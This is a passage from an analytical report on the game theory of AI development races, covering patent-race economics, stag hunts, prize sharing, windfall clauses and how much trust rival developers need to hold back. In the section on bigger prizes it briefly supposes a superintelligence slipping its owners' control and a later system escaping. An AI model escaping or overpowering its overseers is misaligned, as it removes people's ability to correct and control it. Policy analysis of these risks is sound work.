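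Developers' conduct is harder to fake than their words, but also harder to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge never to train a model without adequate safety guarantees in advance. Frontier Voices, a website that compiles statements by people in the field, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company with little enmity toward its rivals might have done the same to protect its revenue, and so might one that thought its rivals dangerous. The decision is evidence that Anthropic prefers racing alongside its rivals (P) to holding back alone (S), which is true in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

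A company's staff and management may also want different things. Frontier Voices reports that 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided" in support of Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. Altman struck a deal with the Pentagon the same week. The letter suggests that some employees felt solidarity with a rival on this issue, but Altman decided what OpenAI would do.

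### If the rival wins safely

How much enmity is justified depends on what a rival would do with an AI it controlled. An optimist can point out that competitors share many values. A rival's safe AI would presumably still cure diseases and create wealth, and even a winner that favoured itself would have little reason to withhold these benefits from everyone else. If so, L is only a little below W. The opposing view is that the winner could permanently impose its will on the loser. Tan assumes this about states, arguing from the premise that the first to build AGI gains dominance over the other's military, economy and diplomacy.

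These are the payoffs for both views and for one in between, with W = 1, D = 9 and a 20% chance of catastrophe:

| | Rival shares most values (L = 0.8) | Losing is bad (L = −1) | Losing is as bad as extinction (L = −9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| **R** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **P** | −1.08 | −1.80 | −5.00 |
| **S** | −1.16 | −2.60 | −9.00 |
| **Enmity** | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Game** | stag hunt | stag hunt | stag hunt |

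All three cases are stag hunts, because the threshold does not depend on L, but they require different amounts of trust. Holding back alone lowers a developer's payoff by 0.08 if the rival shares most of its values and by 4.00 if losing means subjection. A developer that expects shared values can hold back on fairly weak assurance, while one that expects subjection will want to be nearly certain that the rival will hold back too.

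Enmity also affects how carefully the two sides race if they fail to agree. In the precipice model with two teams, μ = 1 and no information about capabilities, both teams take full precautions in the first two cases but only half in the third.

Bessent could therefore fear China and still support an agreement not to build superintelligence, provided he thought a catastrophe likely enough. He would need very good evidence that China was complying. Two American companies should need less evidence about each other, since the loser would still live under the same laws as the winner. But Musk's fear of DeepMind shows that companies can fear domination too.

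Low enmity can also weaken the case for stopping, because with L at 0.8 the game is a deadlock whenever the chance of catastrophe is below about 9%.

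## What economists found about winner-take-all research races

A company can race hard against a rival it neither fears nor dislikes, because only one of them can win the prize. Economists have modelled such contests since the late 1970s, usually as patent races, in which the first company to make an invention gets a legal monopoly and the others get nothing. In this report's notation, W is the value of the patent, and L and D are both 0. The models differ mainly in whether past research can give a company a lead and, if so, how its rival responds.

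### Spending when nobody can pull ahead

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays an amount x at the start. The payment buys a discovery rate h(x), which is the firm's chance of success per unit of time. If its rivals' rates add up to a, the chance that the firm has won by time t is

h/(a + h) × (1 − e^(−(a + h)t))

The fraction is the firm's share of the total discovery rate, and the rest is the chance that somebody has succeeded by then. If the prize is worth V on the day of discovery and the interest rate is r, the firm's expected profit is

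Vh/(a + h + r) − x

A firm that spends more raises its own chance of winning and lowers everyone else's. It ignores the loss to the others, so the firms together spend too much.

Suppose that V = 100, r = 10% a year and h(x) = √x/10. Two firms that could agree on a budget would spend 4 each. Without an agreement, each spends 12.3. These are their expected profits:

| | B spends 4 | B spends 12.3 |
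|---|---|---|
| **A spends 4** | 36.0, 36.0 | 26.7, 41.6 |
| **A spends 12.3** | 41.6, 26.7 | 31.5, 31.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing cuts the average time to discovery from 2.5 years to 1.4, but the firms would rather have waited and kept the money.

If a third firm joins, each spends a little less (10.5), but total spending rises and the discovery comes sooner still. Lee and Wilde's *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation* (1980) showed that the fall in each firm's spending depends on when firms pay. In their version, firms pay a fixed cost at the start and then keep spending until one succeeds. A new rival still makes each firm less likely to win, but it also shortens the time each firm expects to keep paying. With the numbers above, a third firm then raises each firm's spending from 12.9 to 16.7 a year. An AI developer has both kinds of cost, since it builds data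 centres in advance and pays salaries as it goes, so we can't tell from theory alone whether a new competitor makes each existing one spend more.

Doraszelski (2003) calls models like these "memoryless" because what a firm has learned from past research doesn't affect its effort today. No firm can pull ahead, so none has a reason to give up or ease off.

### What a lead does to the race

Four decades before he modelled AI companies with Koh, Drew Fudenberg studied patent races with Gilbert and other colleagues. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), they first assume that a firm's chance of discovery grows with its experience, and that the research is profitable for one firm but not for two that both continue to the end. Under these assumptions, the firm that started first stays in and the other drops out at once, however small the head start.

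If both firms kept going, the one with the head start would be the first to reach a point where it could make a profit even against a competitor. It would then never leave, and the follower would have to quit at a loss. The follower can foresee this, so it quits at the beginning, even if its chance of making the discovery first is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no way to become the favourite.

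The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. It might have a lucky breakthrough at an intermediate stage, or catch up before the leader notices. In the version with delayed information, firms must cover a fixed number of steps, and neither can see what the other is doing in the current period. Suppose the prize is 100, and a firm can take one step per period at a cost of 4 or two steps at a cost of 12. Near the end of the race, the firms behave as follows:

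| Position | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| **Level, four steps to go** | both take two steps | both take two steps |
| **Leader has three steps to go, follower four** | two steps (68%) or one (32%) | quits (91%) or takes two steps (9%) |
| **Two or more steps apart** | one step | quits |

Two firms that are level with four steps to go expect to make 26 each. They would make 34 each if both kept to the slower pace, but either could then make 76 by sprinting and winning outright. A firm with four steps to go and a two-step lead keeps to the slower pace and makes 84. Doubling the prize makes no difference once the gap is two steps, but a leader who is only one step ahead sprints 86% of the time when the prize is doubled.

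In the model by Fudenberg and colleagues, firms race hardest when they are level, and a secure lead lets the leader slow down, as in "Racing to the Precipice" when capabilities were public. However, "Racing to the Precipice", by Armstrong and colleagues, found that public knowledge often makes a race more dangerous, whereas in the Fudenberg model faster news about a rival's progress makes leapfrogging harder. As the delay in that news approaches zero, only firms that are exactly level still compete.

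Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found something similar in a race without luck. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all. Their later paper, *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), added luck. The leader then works harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader relaxes only gradually because the follower is still trying.

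A laggard may also have good reasons to stay. In Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991), nobody knows how hard the problem is, so a rival's partial success lowers the laggard's chance of winning but also suggests that the problem can be solved. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not far behind stays in the contest by taking risks. If the available moves carry almost no risk, and so offer almost no chance of a big jump, a tiny lead is again enough to end the contest.

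How well these models fit AI depends on whether laggards quit. In the models, they quit because second place pays nothing and continuing costs money. A company that can sell the second-best AI system has a reason to keep going, which leaves the leader less room to slow down.

### Starting early or waiting together

In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985), Fudenberg and Tirole studied two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If going first is attractive, each tries to adopt just before the other, until the first adopter does no better than the second. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both adopting late is also an equilibrium, and it is the best outcome in which they adopt together.

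Helen Weeds applied the idea to research. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2000), two firms can each start a project at a cost they can't recover. The value of the patent moves up and down at random, so a firm that waits can avoid paying for a patent that turns out to be worth little. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a discovery rate of 0.1 a year, the interest rate is 10% and the patent is now worth 500. The expected profits then depend on how much the patent's value fluctuates in a year:

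| | Volatility 40% | Volatility 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting first** | 77 | 88 |
| **Starting later, after the rival** | 68 | 86 |
| **Both waiting for the best joint date** | 75 | 101 |

At 40% volatility, the firms no longer both wait, because a firm that expects its rival to wait does better by starting. Each tries to start first, and research begins when the patent is worth only 282. At that point each firm expects a profit of 20, although a binding agreement to wait would have been worth 28.

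At 80%, neither firm wants to start while the other waits, because starting early would give the rival a reason to start sooner too and set off the race. Both can wait until the patent is worth 1,500, whereas a firm with no competitor would start at 1,000. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end.

Fear of being beaten to the patent can still stop the firms from waiting. If each expects the other to start early, research at 80% volatility begins when the patent is worth 477, and each firm's expected payoff is 81 instead of the 96 it could get if both waited. Weeds calls this "attack as a means of defence" and finds it somewhat irrational, because both firms would do better by coordinating on a later date. Their situation is much like a stag hunt, even though the winner gets the whole patent.

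In Weeds's calculations, joint waiting is more likely when volatility and the interest rate are high and the discovery rate is low, because a low discovery rate makes a head start worth little. This result is discouraging for AI if developers expect the last stage to go quickly. Joint waiting also ends with both firms starting at the same time, so waiting out of fear of a race postpones the rush without preventing it. Two firms that planned their research together would start one project earlier and the other later.

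### Races in the laboratory

Experiments give the theory of leads mixed support. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested the 1987 model of Harris and Vickers. Tied players did invest more nearer the end. But leaders invested no more than followers close behind them, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened.

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, had more success with a race based on the 1983 model. They ran eight sessions in which each participant played ten races against randomly chosen, anonymous opponents. In every round, players chose no, low or high effort, and both gained an extra point of knowledge if both invested. Players made the most effort when level, less when ahead and least when behind, and their behaviour moved closer to the theory in the second half of the sessions. However, they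 wasted effort even when one player started ahead, where the theory predicts no waste. Progress did not depend on luck, which may be why players found it easier to see when a race was lost.

Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo (2005) that bears more directly on restraint. Players could cooperate on research or work independently. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started apart, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. Rivals may therefore find it easiest to reach an agreement when they are level, but hardest to keep it near the end of the race.

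### What racing does to quality

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured whether competitors cut corners, which none of these experiments did. They used data from structural biology, where scientists compete to be the first to publish a protein's three-dimensional structure. The Protein Data Bank, an international archive, records when teams worked on the same structure and gives objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data.

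Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using facts that scientists knew before they started the project. Projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to be in a race than projects at the 10th. Teams finished the more promising projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

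Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins and who care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal article, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty were the explanation, these groups' quality should drop just as much on promising proteins, but it dropped less. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they had strong competition expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks.

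This is good evidence that competition itself leads careful people to hurry, especially on the most important work. But the winner need not take the whole prize. In an earlier study of the same field, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish.

The harm in structural biology was mostly wasted money and, unlike an AI catastrophe, could be largely repaired by repeating the work. Other teams later redid the poor structures and recovered most of the lost quality, at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion.

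### Adding a failure that harms every competitor

In a patent race, a firm that fails loses what it spent, and its rivals are no worse off. Tan notes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that in earlier work on the timing of investment, a firm can lose no more than the cost of its own project. Economists therefore worried mainly about waste, and a firm's best response to a rival's failure was to carry on.

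A shared catastrophe changes even the simplest of these races. Take Loury's example again, and suppose that the discovery has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm 500. A safe discovery is worth 125, so the expected prize is still 100. If both firms race, each now spends 9.2. These are the payoffs if the alternative is to do no research:

| | B stays out | B races |
|---|---|---|
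| **A stays out** | 0, 0 | −75, −9 |
| **A races** | −9, −75 | −52, −52 |

The prisoner's dilemma over how much to spend has become a stag hunt over whether to do the research at all. The same game appears in Tan's "suicide region", where each side races only because it expects the other to.

A larger D slows this race, unlike the one in Tan's model. Doubling D to 1,000 cuts each firm's spending from 9.2 to 4. This happens because a second researcher brings forward both the discovery and the possible disaster, and firms that discount the future at 10% a year would rather have the disaster later. If they did not discount the future, D would have no effect here either. So in this model, when a rival is racing, the severity of a catastrophe restrains a developer only to the extent that the developer values the extra time before it happens.

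The leader in a patent race can let a desperate laggard take a risk and fail. If the risk is deploying an untested AI, failure could harm the leader too, so even a leader with a secure lead has a reason to offer the laggard part of the prize to drop out.

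## How much of the AI prize goes to the first developer

How much a leader must offer a laggard depends on how much of the prize the leader would otherwise keep. Unlike a patent holder, the first developer of artificial general intelligence gets no legal monopoly. It can take the whole prize only if its rivals can't catch up or it can stop them from trying.

### How a first developer could keep everything

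An AI that can do AI research helps to build its successor, which then does the research better. If this speeds up progress, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in ability. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its AI starts to make research ten times as fast. By the time its rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken two and a half years at the old speed. This is partly why Tan, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the second mover almost none of the prize.

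Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The jump in capability has to be extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise keep pace through their own projects or attack the leader's project before it was finished. The AI also has to defeat nuclear deterrence. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that it could, because nobody can rehearse a disarming first strike under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys, move its weapons around or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, even a state with a huge lead in AI could not safely invade a nuclear power. But another contributor, Karl Mueller, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a government might still race for a decisive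 military advantage even if none is possible.

A commercial lead could sustain itself through customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies that keep their models private may be able to train them directly on user feedback. Revenue also pays for the next round of investment, so a company with more users would have both better training data and more money for computing power.

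### How long leads have lasted

So far, no company has kept the lead for long. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the lead on that score passed between OpenAI and Google four times, usually by about one point, much less than the uncertainty in the scores. According to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns at the top in September and October. By December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was in front.

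Companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured their lag as the time since a proprietary model first matched the best open-weight one. On December 3, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model. A leader that released nothing for three months would therefore be level with a free model.

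The lag has shown no steady trend. It was 71 days when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, and 64 days when Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months.

These figures may make followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also varies by skill. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tests in July, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. The gap has probably narrowed since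 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, but the July results show that a developer with a few months' lead on general tests can be much further ahead in a skill with military uses.

Interconnects notes that many people still pay for the most capable model even though open models have improved. The best closed models keep letting people do new and more valuable tasks, while open models cut the price of tasks that AI can already do. But being first did not secure the whole market. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, and Anthropic started selling its models after OpenAI did.

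All this is good evidence against a winner-take-all market in today's AI. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because if the argument from self-improvement is right, the pattern will no longer hold once AI does most of the research.

### Why followers keep up

One way a follower can copy is distillation, which means training its own model on a better model's outputs. 佘 describes a growing dispute over how much Chinese companies depend on it. American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI have complained of distillation, while Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's progress to its own design. 佘 argues that Chinese models do not depend entirely on distillation, because K3.1 Pro improved after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. The model might still have improved faster with more copying.

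Spies can also steal a model outright. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that only level five would stop the most determined operations by a well-equipped state. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked key information to the Soviet Union. They think the leader faces a dilemma, because rivals will keep pace if their spying works and have more reason to attack if it fails.

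Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether a small lead is enough for domination. An AI thirty steps ahead of today's might defeat one fifteen steps ahead, but not one twenty-nine steps ahead. Military strength also depends on how many drones and other weapons a country can make, and factories take time to build even with AI. If the gains come mainly from using AI across an economy, a country that adopts it well could do better than the one that invented it.

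The stag hunt becomes a harmony game if the follower gets a large enough share of the prize. In Tan's earlier example, with a prize of 10, a 20% risk and an investment cost of 1, the threshold is 44%. Above that, going second is better than going first, because the follower's savings on investment more than make up for its smaller share. The example leaves out a danger of fast copying, that every follower with a copy of a dangerous AI could cause a disaster of its own.

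### When a bigger prize means more danger

Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive prize (a very large W) can't be separated from a grave danger (a very large D). People who want to race assume that a superintelligence could overpower every military on Earth. If its owner lost control of it, the owner's military would be as helpless as anyone else's.

They also argue that the same assumption raises p. To be decisive, the AI would have to defeat every other advanced AI and every army, which suggests it had improved extremely quickly. Control methods that worked on earlier versions might then fail, and its developers would have little time to find new ones.

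Their argument allows for a large prize with a low risk of accident, since they take no position on how likely a loss of control is. With W = 1 and D = 9, mutual restraint is self-enforcing in Papenhausen's model only if p is at least 10%, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma if rapid progress doubled the risk from 2% to 4%. A government that believed its engineers could reliably control AI at any speed of development could expect a huge prize and little danger without contradicting itself. D also stops growing with W once an AI is powerful enough to cause extinction, because more power can then make victory more valuable but can't make extinction any worse.

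A leader might also pull ahead gradually, giving safety research time to keep up. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual lead is less likely to produce a decisive advantage, because rivals would see it coming and the technology would spread in the meantime.

Building even a perfectly controlled AI could provoke a war, because rivals might attack the project before it was finished. Suppose the risk of losing control is only 2%, so that building alone is worth 0.80 if no war breaks out. With a 10% chance that the rival attacks and ends the project, building alone is better than mutual restraint unless the harm from war is at least 7.2, or four-fifths of the harm from a catastrophe. With a 30% chance, harm of about 1.9 is enough to make restraint better. The danger of war can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt even when the technology is safe, but only if an attack is fairly likely or the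 war would be very harmful.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which would make a coup much easier. The prize might then be enormous for a company's chief executive or a president, and much smaller for the citizens on whose behalf they were racing.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can dominate others only if it controls its AI, and that explosive self-improvement makes losing control more likely. They add that controlling the first AGI would not end the danger, because a later system could escape or people could gradually hand over power to AI. They start from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then lower P to 1 to reflect the dangers of racing and T to 3 to reflect doubts about domination.

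Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, because the payoff from racing while the rival holds back (T) no longer exceeds the payoff from mutual restraint (R). But the two are equal, so a state that expects its rival to hold back loses nothing by racing, and if the rival races, racing is still better. The paper describes its numbers as rough rankings. If T had fallen only to 3.5, the game would have remained a prisoner's dilemma, so the conclusion depends on how much the prize shrinks.

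### Promising the prize away

A developer can also choose to shrink its own prize. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise to give a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the "racing to the precipice" model. The clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm commits its profits unless its rivals do too.

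Their result depends on how much the firms like the causes. Let τ be the share pledged and d the "donation enmity", which is 0 if a firm values the donation as much as keeping the money and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause multiplies the value of winning by 1 − τd. It also lowers the enmity between firms from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

With less to gain from beating each other, firms take more care. These are the results for two firms with e = 0.5, μ = 2 and d = 0.2, if they sign before they know their capabilities and learn them before choosing their safety levels:

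| Share pledged | Enmity between firms | Risk of disaster | Each firm's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.50 | 23% | 0.58 |
| **Half** | 0.28 | 13% | 0.67 |
| **All** | 0 | 0% | 0.80 |

Each firm does best if both pledge all their profits, because the gain in safety is worth more to it than the money it would give up by winning. This holds if d is at most about 0.4. With five firms, the limit rises to about 0.67 because the race without a clause is so dangerous. The five firms would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to the chosen causes.

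Firms that already know who is ahead may sign too. Suppose the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 50%, and d is still 0.2. A pledge of 56% is enough for full safety and raises the leader's payoff from 0.50 to 0.89. But a leader so far ahead that it already takes full precautions would lose money by signing and get no extra safety.

### How much would a winner have to share?

Tan calculates how much of the prize the follower must get to close the "suicide region", where states deploy AI at an expected loss. If π is the chance of safe success (1 − p in the earlier notation), the critical share is

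k* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

With π = 0.8, D = 100 and I = 1, this is 20/41, or about 0.49. The two states together break even on deployment at a prize of 51.25. The expected value of that prize is 41, of which the leader gets 21 and the follower 20. The leader's extra 1 just covers its investment, so at any smaller prize neither state wants to go first.

The critical share is always below one half, but it approaches one half as D rises, so the two states have to divide the prize more equally when a catastrophe would be worse. If each state lost only 5 in a catastrophe, a third of the prize would be enough.

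Sharing could also prevent a last-minute sprint. In the earlier example of two states waiting for safety research to cut the risk to 5%, the first to deploy would get 13 and the other −5, so each had a reason to deploy early. If the first to deploy gave the other 47% of the prize of 20, both would get 4 whoever went first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize sharing.

### Why the loser might not believe it

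A promise to share is hard to believe because the winner has to keep it after winning. Suppose both states think there is a 90% chance that any winner would keep its word. To give the loser an expected share of 49%, the winner has to promise 54% of the prize. If the chance is only 50%, it has to promise 98%, and if the chance is below 49%, even promising the whole prize is not enough.

Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. They also argue that their clause is credible, because firms that learn their rivals' capabilities would usually prefer keeping the clause to having none. That gives firms a reason to keep it during the race, when it still makes everybody safer, but not afterwards. By then the winner's AI has already proved safe, and breaking the promise would simply bring the winner more money.

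A company could reduce this problem by giving rivals shares in its business in advance, as long as courts could still enforce the rivals' rights. Military supremacy is much harder to share, because the winner might be able to ignore any court or treaty. A state that feared domination would be safer with a pact to share technology during the race, like the one Stafford and Trager describe, than with a promise to share afterwards.

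## How sure each side must be of the other

Developers have as much reason to doubt a rival's promise to hold back as a winner's promise to share. In an assurance game, doubt about whether a rival will hold back can be enough to start a race.

Suppose A thinks B will restrain with probability q. A can then expect qR + (1 − q)S from restraint and qT + (1 − q)P from racing. Restraint is at least as good if q(R − T) is no smaller than (1 − q)(P − S), which means

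q ≥ (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

R − T is what A loses by racing when B would have held back, and P − S is what A loses by holding back when B races. With Papenhausen's payoffs and W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9, the confidence A needs falls quickly as the chance of catastrophe rises:

| | p = 12% | p = 15% | p = 20% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R − T** | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| **P − S** | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
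| **Confidence needed** | 81% | 63% | 44% | 26% |

When both developers put the risk at 12%, neither gains by racing if the other holds back, but a developer that is 75% sure its rival will hold back still races. If a warning sign raised both estimates to 20%, being 75% sure would be more than enough for a developer to hold back.

Fear of losing, by contrast, raises the confidence a developer needs in its rival. At a 20% risk, a developer needs to be only 7% sure of a rival that shares most of its values (L = 0.8), but 80% sure if losing is as bad as extinction (L = −9). In the RAND model of two countries, the confidence needed is the gain from accelerating alone divided by the shared harm c, so it is 60% when the gain is 24 and c is 40.

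A can fall short of the threshold even if it knows that B has the payoffs of a stag hunt. Suppose p is 12% and A thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B expects A to race. B would race in that case, so A is only 80% sure that B won't race. A needs to be 81% sure, so it races, which confirms B's expectation if B had it.

### Risk dominance

A developer that knows nothing about its rival's intentions might treat restraint and racing as equally likely. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy has the higher expected payoff under that assumption. The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed the idea, contrasted it with payoff dominance. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that is better for everyone.

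Mutual restraint is risk-dominant when each developer needs less than 50% confidence that the other will restrain, which is the case when R − T is larger than P − S. With the numbers above, this happens once p passes about 18%. When p is between 10% and 18%, both developers would be better off restraining together, but racing is the safer choice. At p = 12%, a developer who thinks the other is equally likely to race or restrain expects −0.64 from racing and −0.98 from restraint.

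Risk dominance is a guess about what people do when they have little evidence about each other, and a developer with good evidence about its rival should use that evidence instead. At 12%, a developer that is 90% sure its rival will restrain should restrain too, even though racing is risk-dominant.

### Five ways to make restraint easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the same inequality and draw five factors from it. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, restraint means developing AI "responsibly", with risks that most people would consider tolerable. One of the factors is trust, which is q itself, and each of the others changes one payoff. Starting from the game at p = 12%, these are the effects of improving each payoff by 0.30:

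| Factor | What changes | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | q rises | 81%, as before |
| **Shared upside** | R rises by 0.30 | 64% |
| **Low advantage** | T falls by 0.30 | 64% |
| **Low exposure** | S rises by 0.30 | 74% |
| **Shared downside** | P falls by 0.30 | 74% |

R and T matter more than S and P in this example because racing is risk-dominant. Once restraint is risk-dominant, S and P matter more, so protecting a developer that holds back alone helps more than rewarding mutual restraint.

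Most real policies change two payoffs at once. Askell and colleagues point out that liability for unsafe products makes racing less attractive whatever the rival does, so it lowers both T and P. If it lowered each by 0.30, the confidence needed would fall to 54%. If customers instead paid 0.30 more for a safe product, R and S would rise and the confidence needed would also fall to 54%.

If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it more in return, and a visible loss of trust is likewise returned. Trust is harder to build when companies disagree about the danger, because a cautious company will expect a less cautious one to see little harm in racing, and so may race too.

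### The trust dilemma with two cells exchanged

Katzke and Futerman think states need rather little confidence to refrain from building superintelligence. They illustrate their trust dilemma with this table:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

With the row player's payoff first, as is usual, R is 10, S is 2, P is 1 and T is 0. A player then gets 10 instead of 0 by cooperating if the other side cooperates, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side defects. Cooperating is better either way, so this is a harmony game, and neither side needs to trust the other. But Katzke and Futerman write that if one player defects, the other does better to defect as well, so the two off-diagonal cells seem to be swapped.

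A later version of their argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025), has no table, but it describes states that race only if they believe others are racing. That fits the corrected reading, with T = 2 and S = 0. The game is then a stag hunt, and each side must be at least 1/(8 + 1) = 1/9, or about 11%, sure that the other won't race.

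The payoffs are only illustrative, but Katzke and Futerman also claim that, in general, the confidence needed falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. They conclude that the extreme dangers of a race make imperfect verification good enough. This is true if the danger also makes racing alone less attractive, but it can be false if the danger lies in losing. When L falls from −1 to −9 at a 20% risk, the gap between R and P widens from 1.80 to 5.00, but the confidence needed rises from 44% to 80%.

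Their own assumptions point towards the less comfortable case. Their states want above all to survive, and consider domination by a rival as bad as a loss of control. In Papenhausen's model, that means roughly W = 0 and L = −D. The confidence needed is then

(1 − p)/(1 + p)

however large D is. It is 82% if building carries a 10% risk of disaster and 67% if the risk is 20%. It falls to 1/9 only if the risk is 80%. The danger of war can supply part of that risk. Katzke and Futerman may therefore be right that the game is a trust dilemma and still be too optimistic about how little trust it takes.

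### More than two developers

Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everybody, and that the payoffs are otherwise the same. If each of n developers restrains independently with probability q, any one of them can expect all the others to restrain with probability q to the power n − 1. This is how sure it must be of each rival:

| Developers | p = 12% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
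| **2** | 81% | 44% |
| **3** | 90% | 67% |
| **5** | 95% | 82% |
| **10** | 98% | 91% |

If five developers are each 90% likely to hold back, the chance that a given developer's four rivals all do so is 66%. That is enough for the developer to hold back too if the risk is 20%, but not if it is 12%. The chance is higher than 66% if the developers' choices are linked, since companies that have seen the same warning sign or signed the same treaty will tend to act alike.

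An agreement that could survive one developer racing would be much easier to rely on. If each of the four rivals has a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that at least three do is 95%. But then every developer would like to be the one that races.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models this problem for ethics guidelines, where restraint means following a proposed norm. Each member of a group starts with an endowment, and following the norm costs a fraction c of it. If enough members follow the norm, nobody loses anything else. If too few follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction m of the endowment with probability r.

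One member's sacrifice changes the result only if the group would otherwise be exactly one follower short. Following is therefore worthwhile if the chance of being decisive is above c/(rm). If c is 0.1 and rm is 0.5, this threshold is 20%. Suppose half the group must follow, and each of the others does so half the time. The chance of being decisive is then 50% in a group of two, 25% in a group of ten and 18% in a group of twenty, so following is worthwhile in the group of ten but not in the group of twenty. If everybody must follow, the game becomes an assurance game, and each member must be more than c/(rm) confident that all the others will follow.

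LaCroix and Mohseni simulated a population of 100 researchers who tend to copy whoever is doing better. Cooperation did best when groups were small, researchers gave up little by following the norm, and the perceived risk of failure was high. They therefore recommend voluntary agreements in small groups, such as single laboratories, and warn against combining many demands in one document. They doubt that a recommendation for all 193 UNESCO member states would achieve much.

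The advice about small groups suits norms whose benefits stay within the group, because in the model each group suffers only from its own failures. If an eleventh laboratory raced and built a catastrophic AI, an agreement among ten careful laboratories would not protect them, so developers can't make the problem easier just by dividing into smaller groups.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments show how badly adding players can damage trust. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil reported the classic ones in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Everyone in a group privately chooses an effort level from 1 to 7, and each player's earnings depend on that choice and on the lowest choice in the group. If all choose 7, each earns $1.30. A player who chooses 1 earns $0.70 for certain, and a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only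 $0.10.

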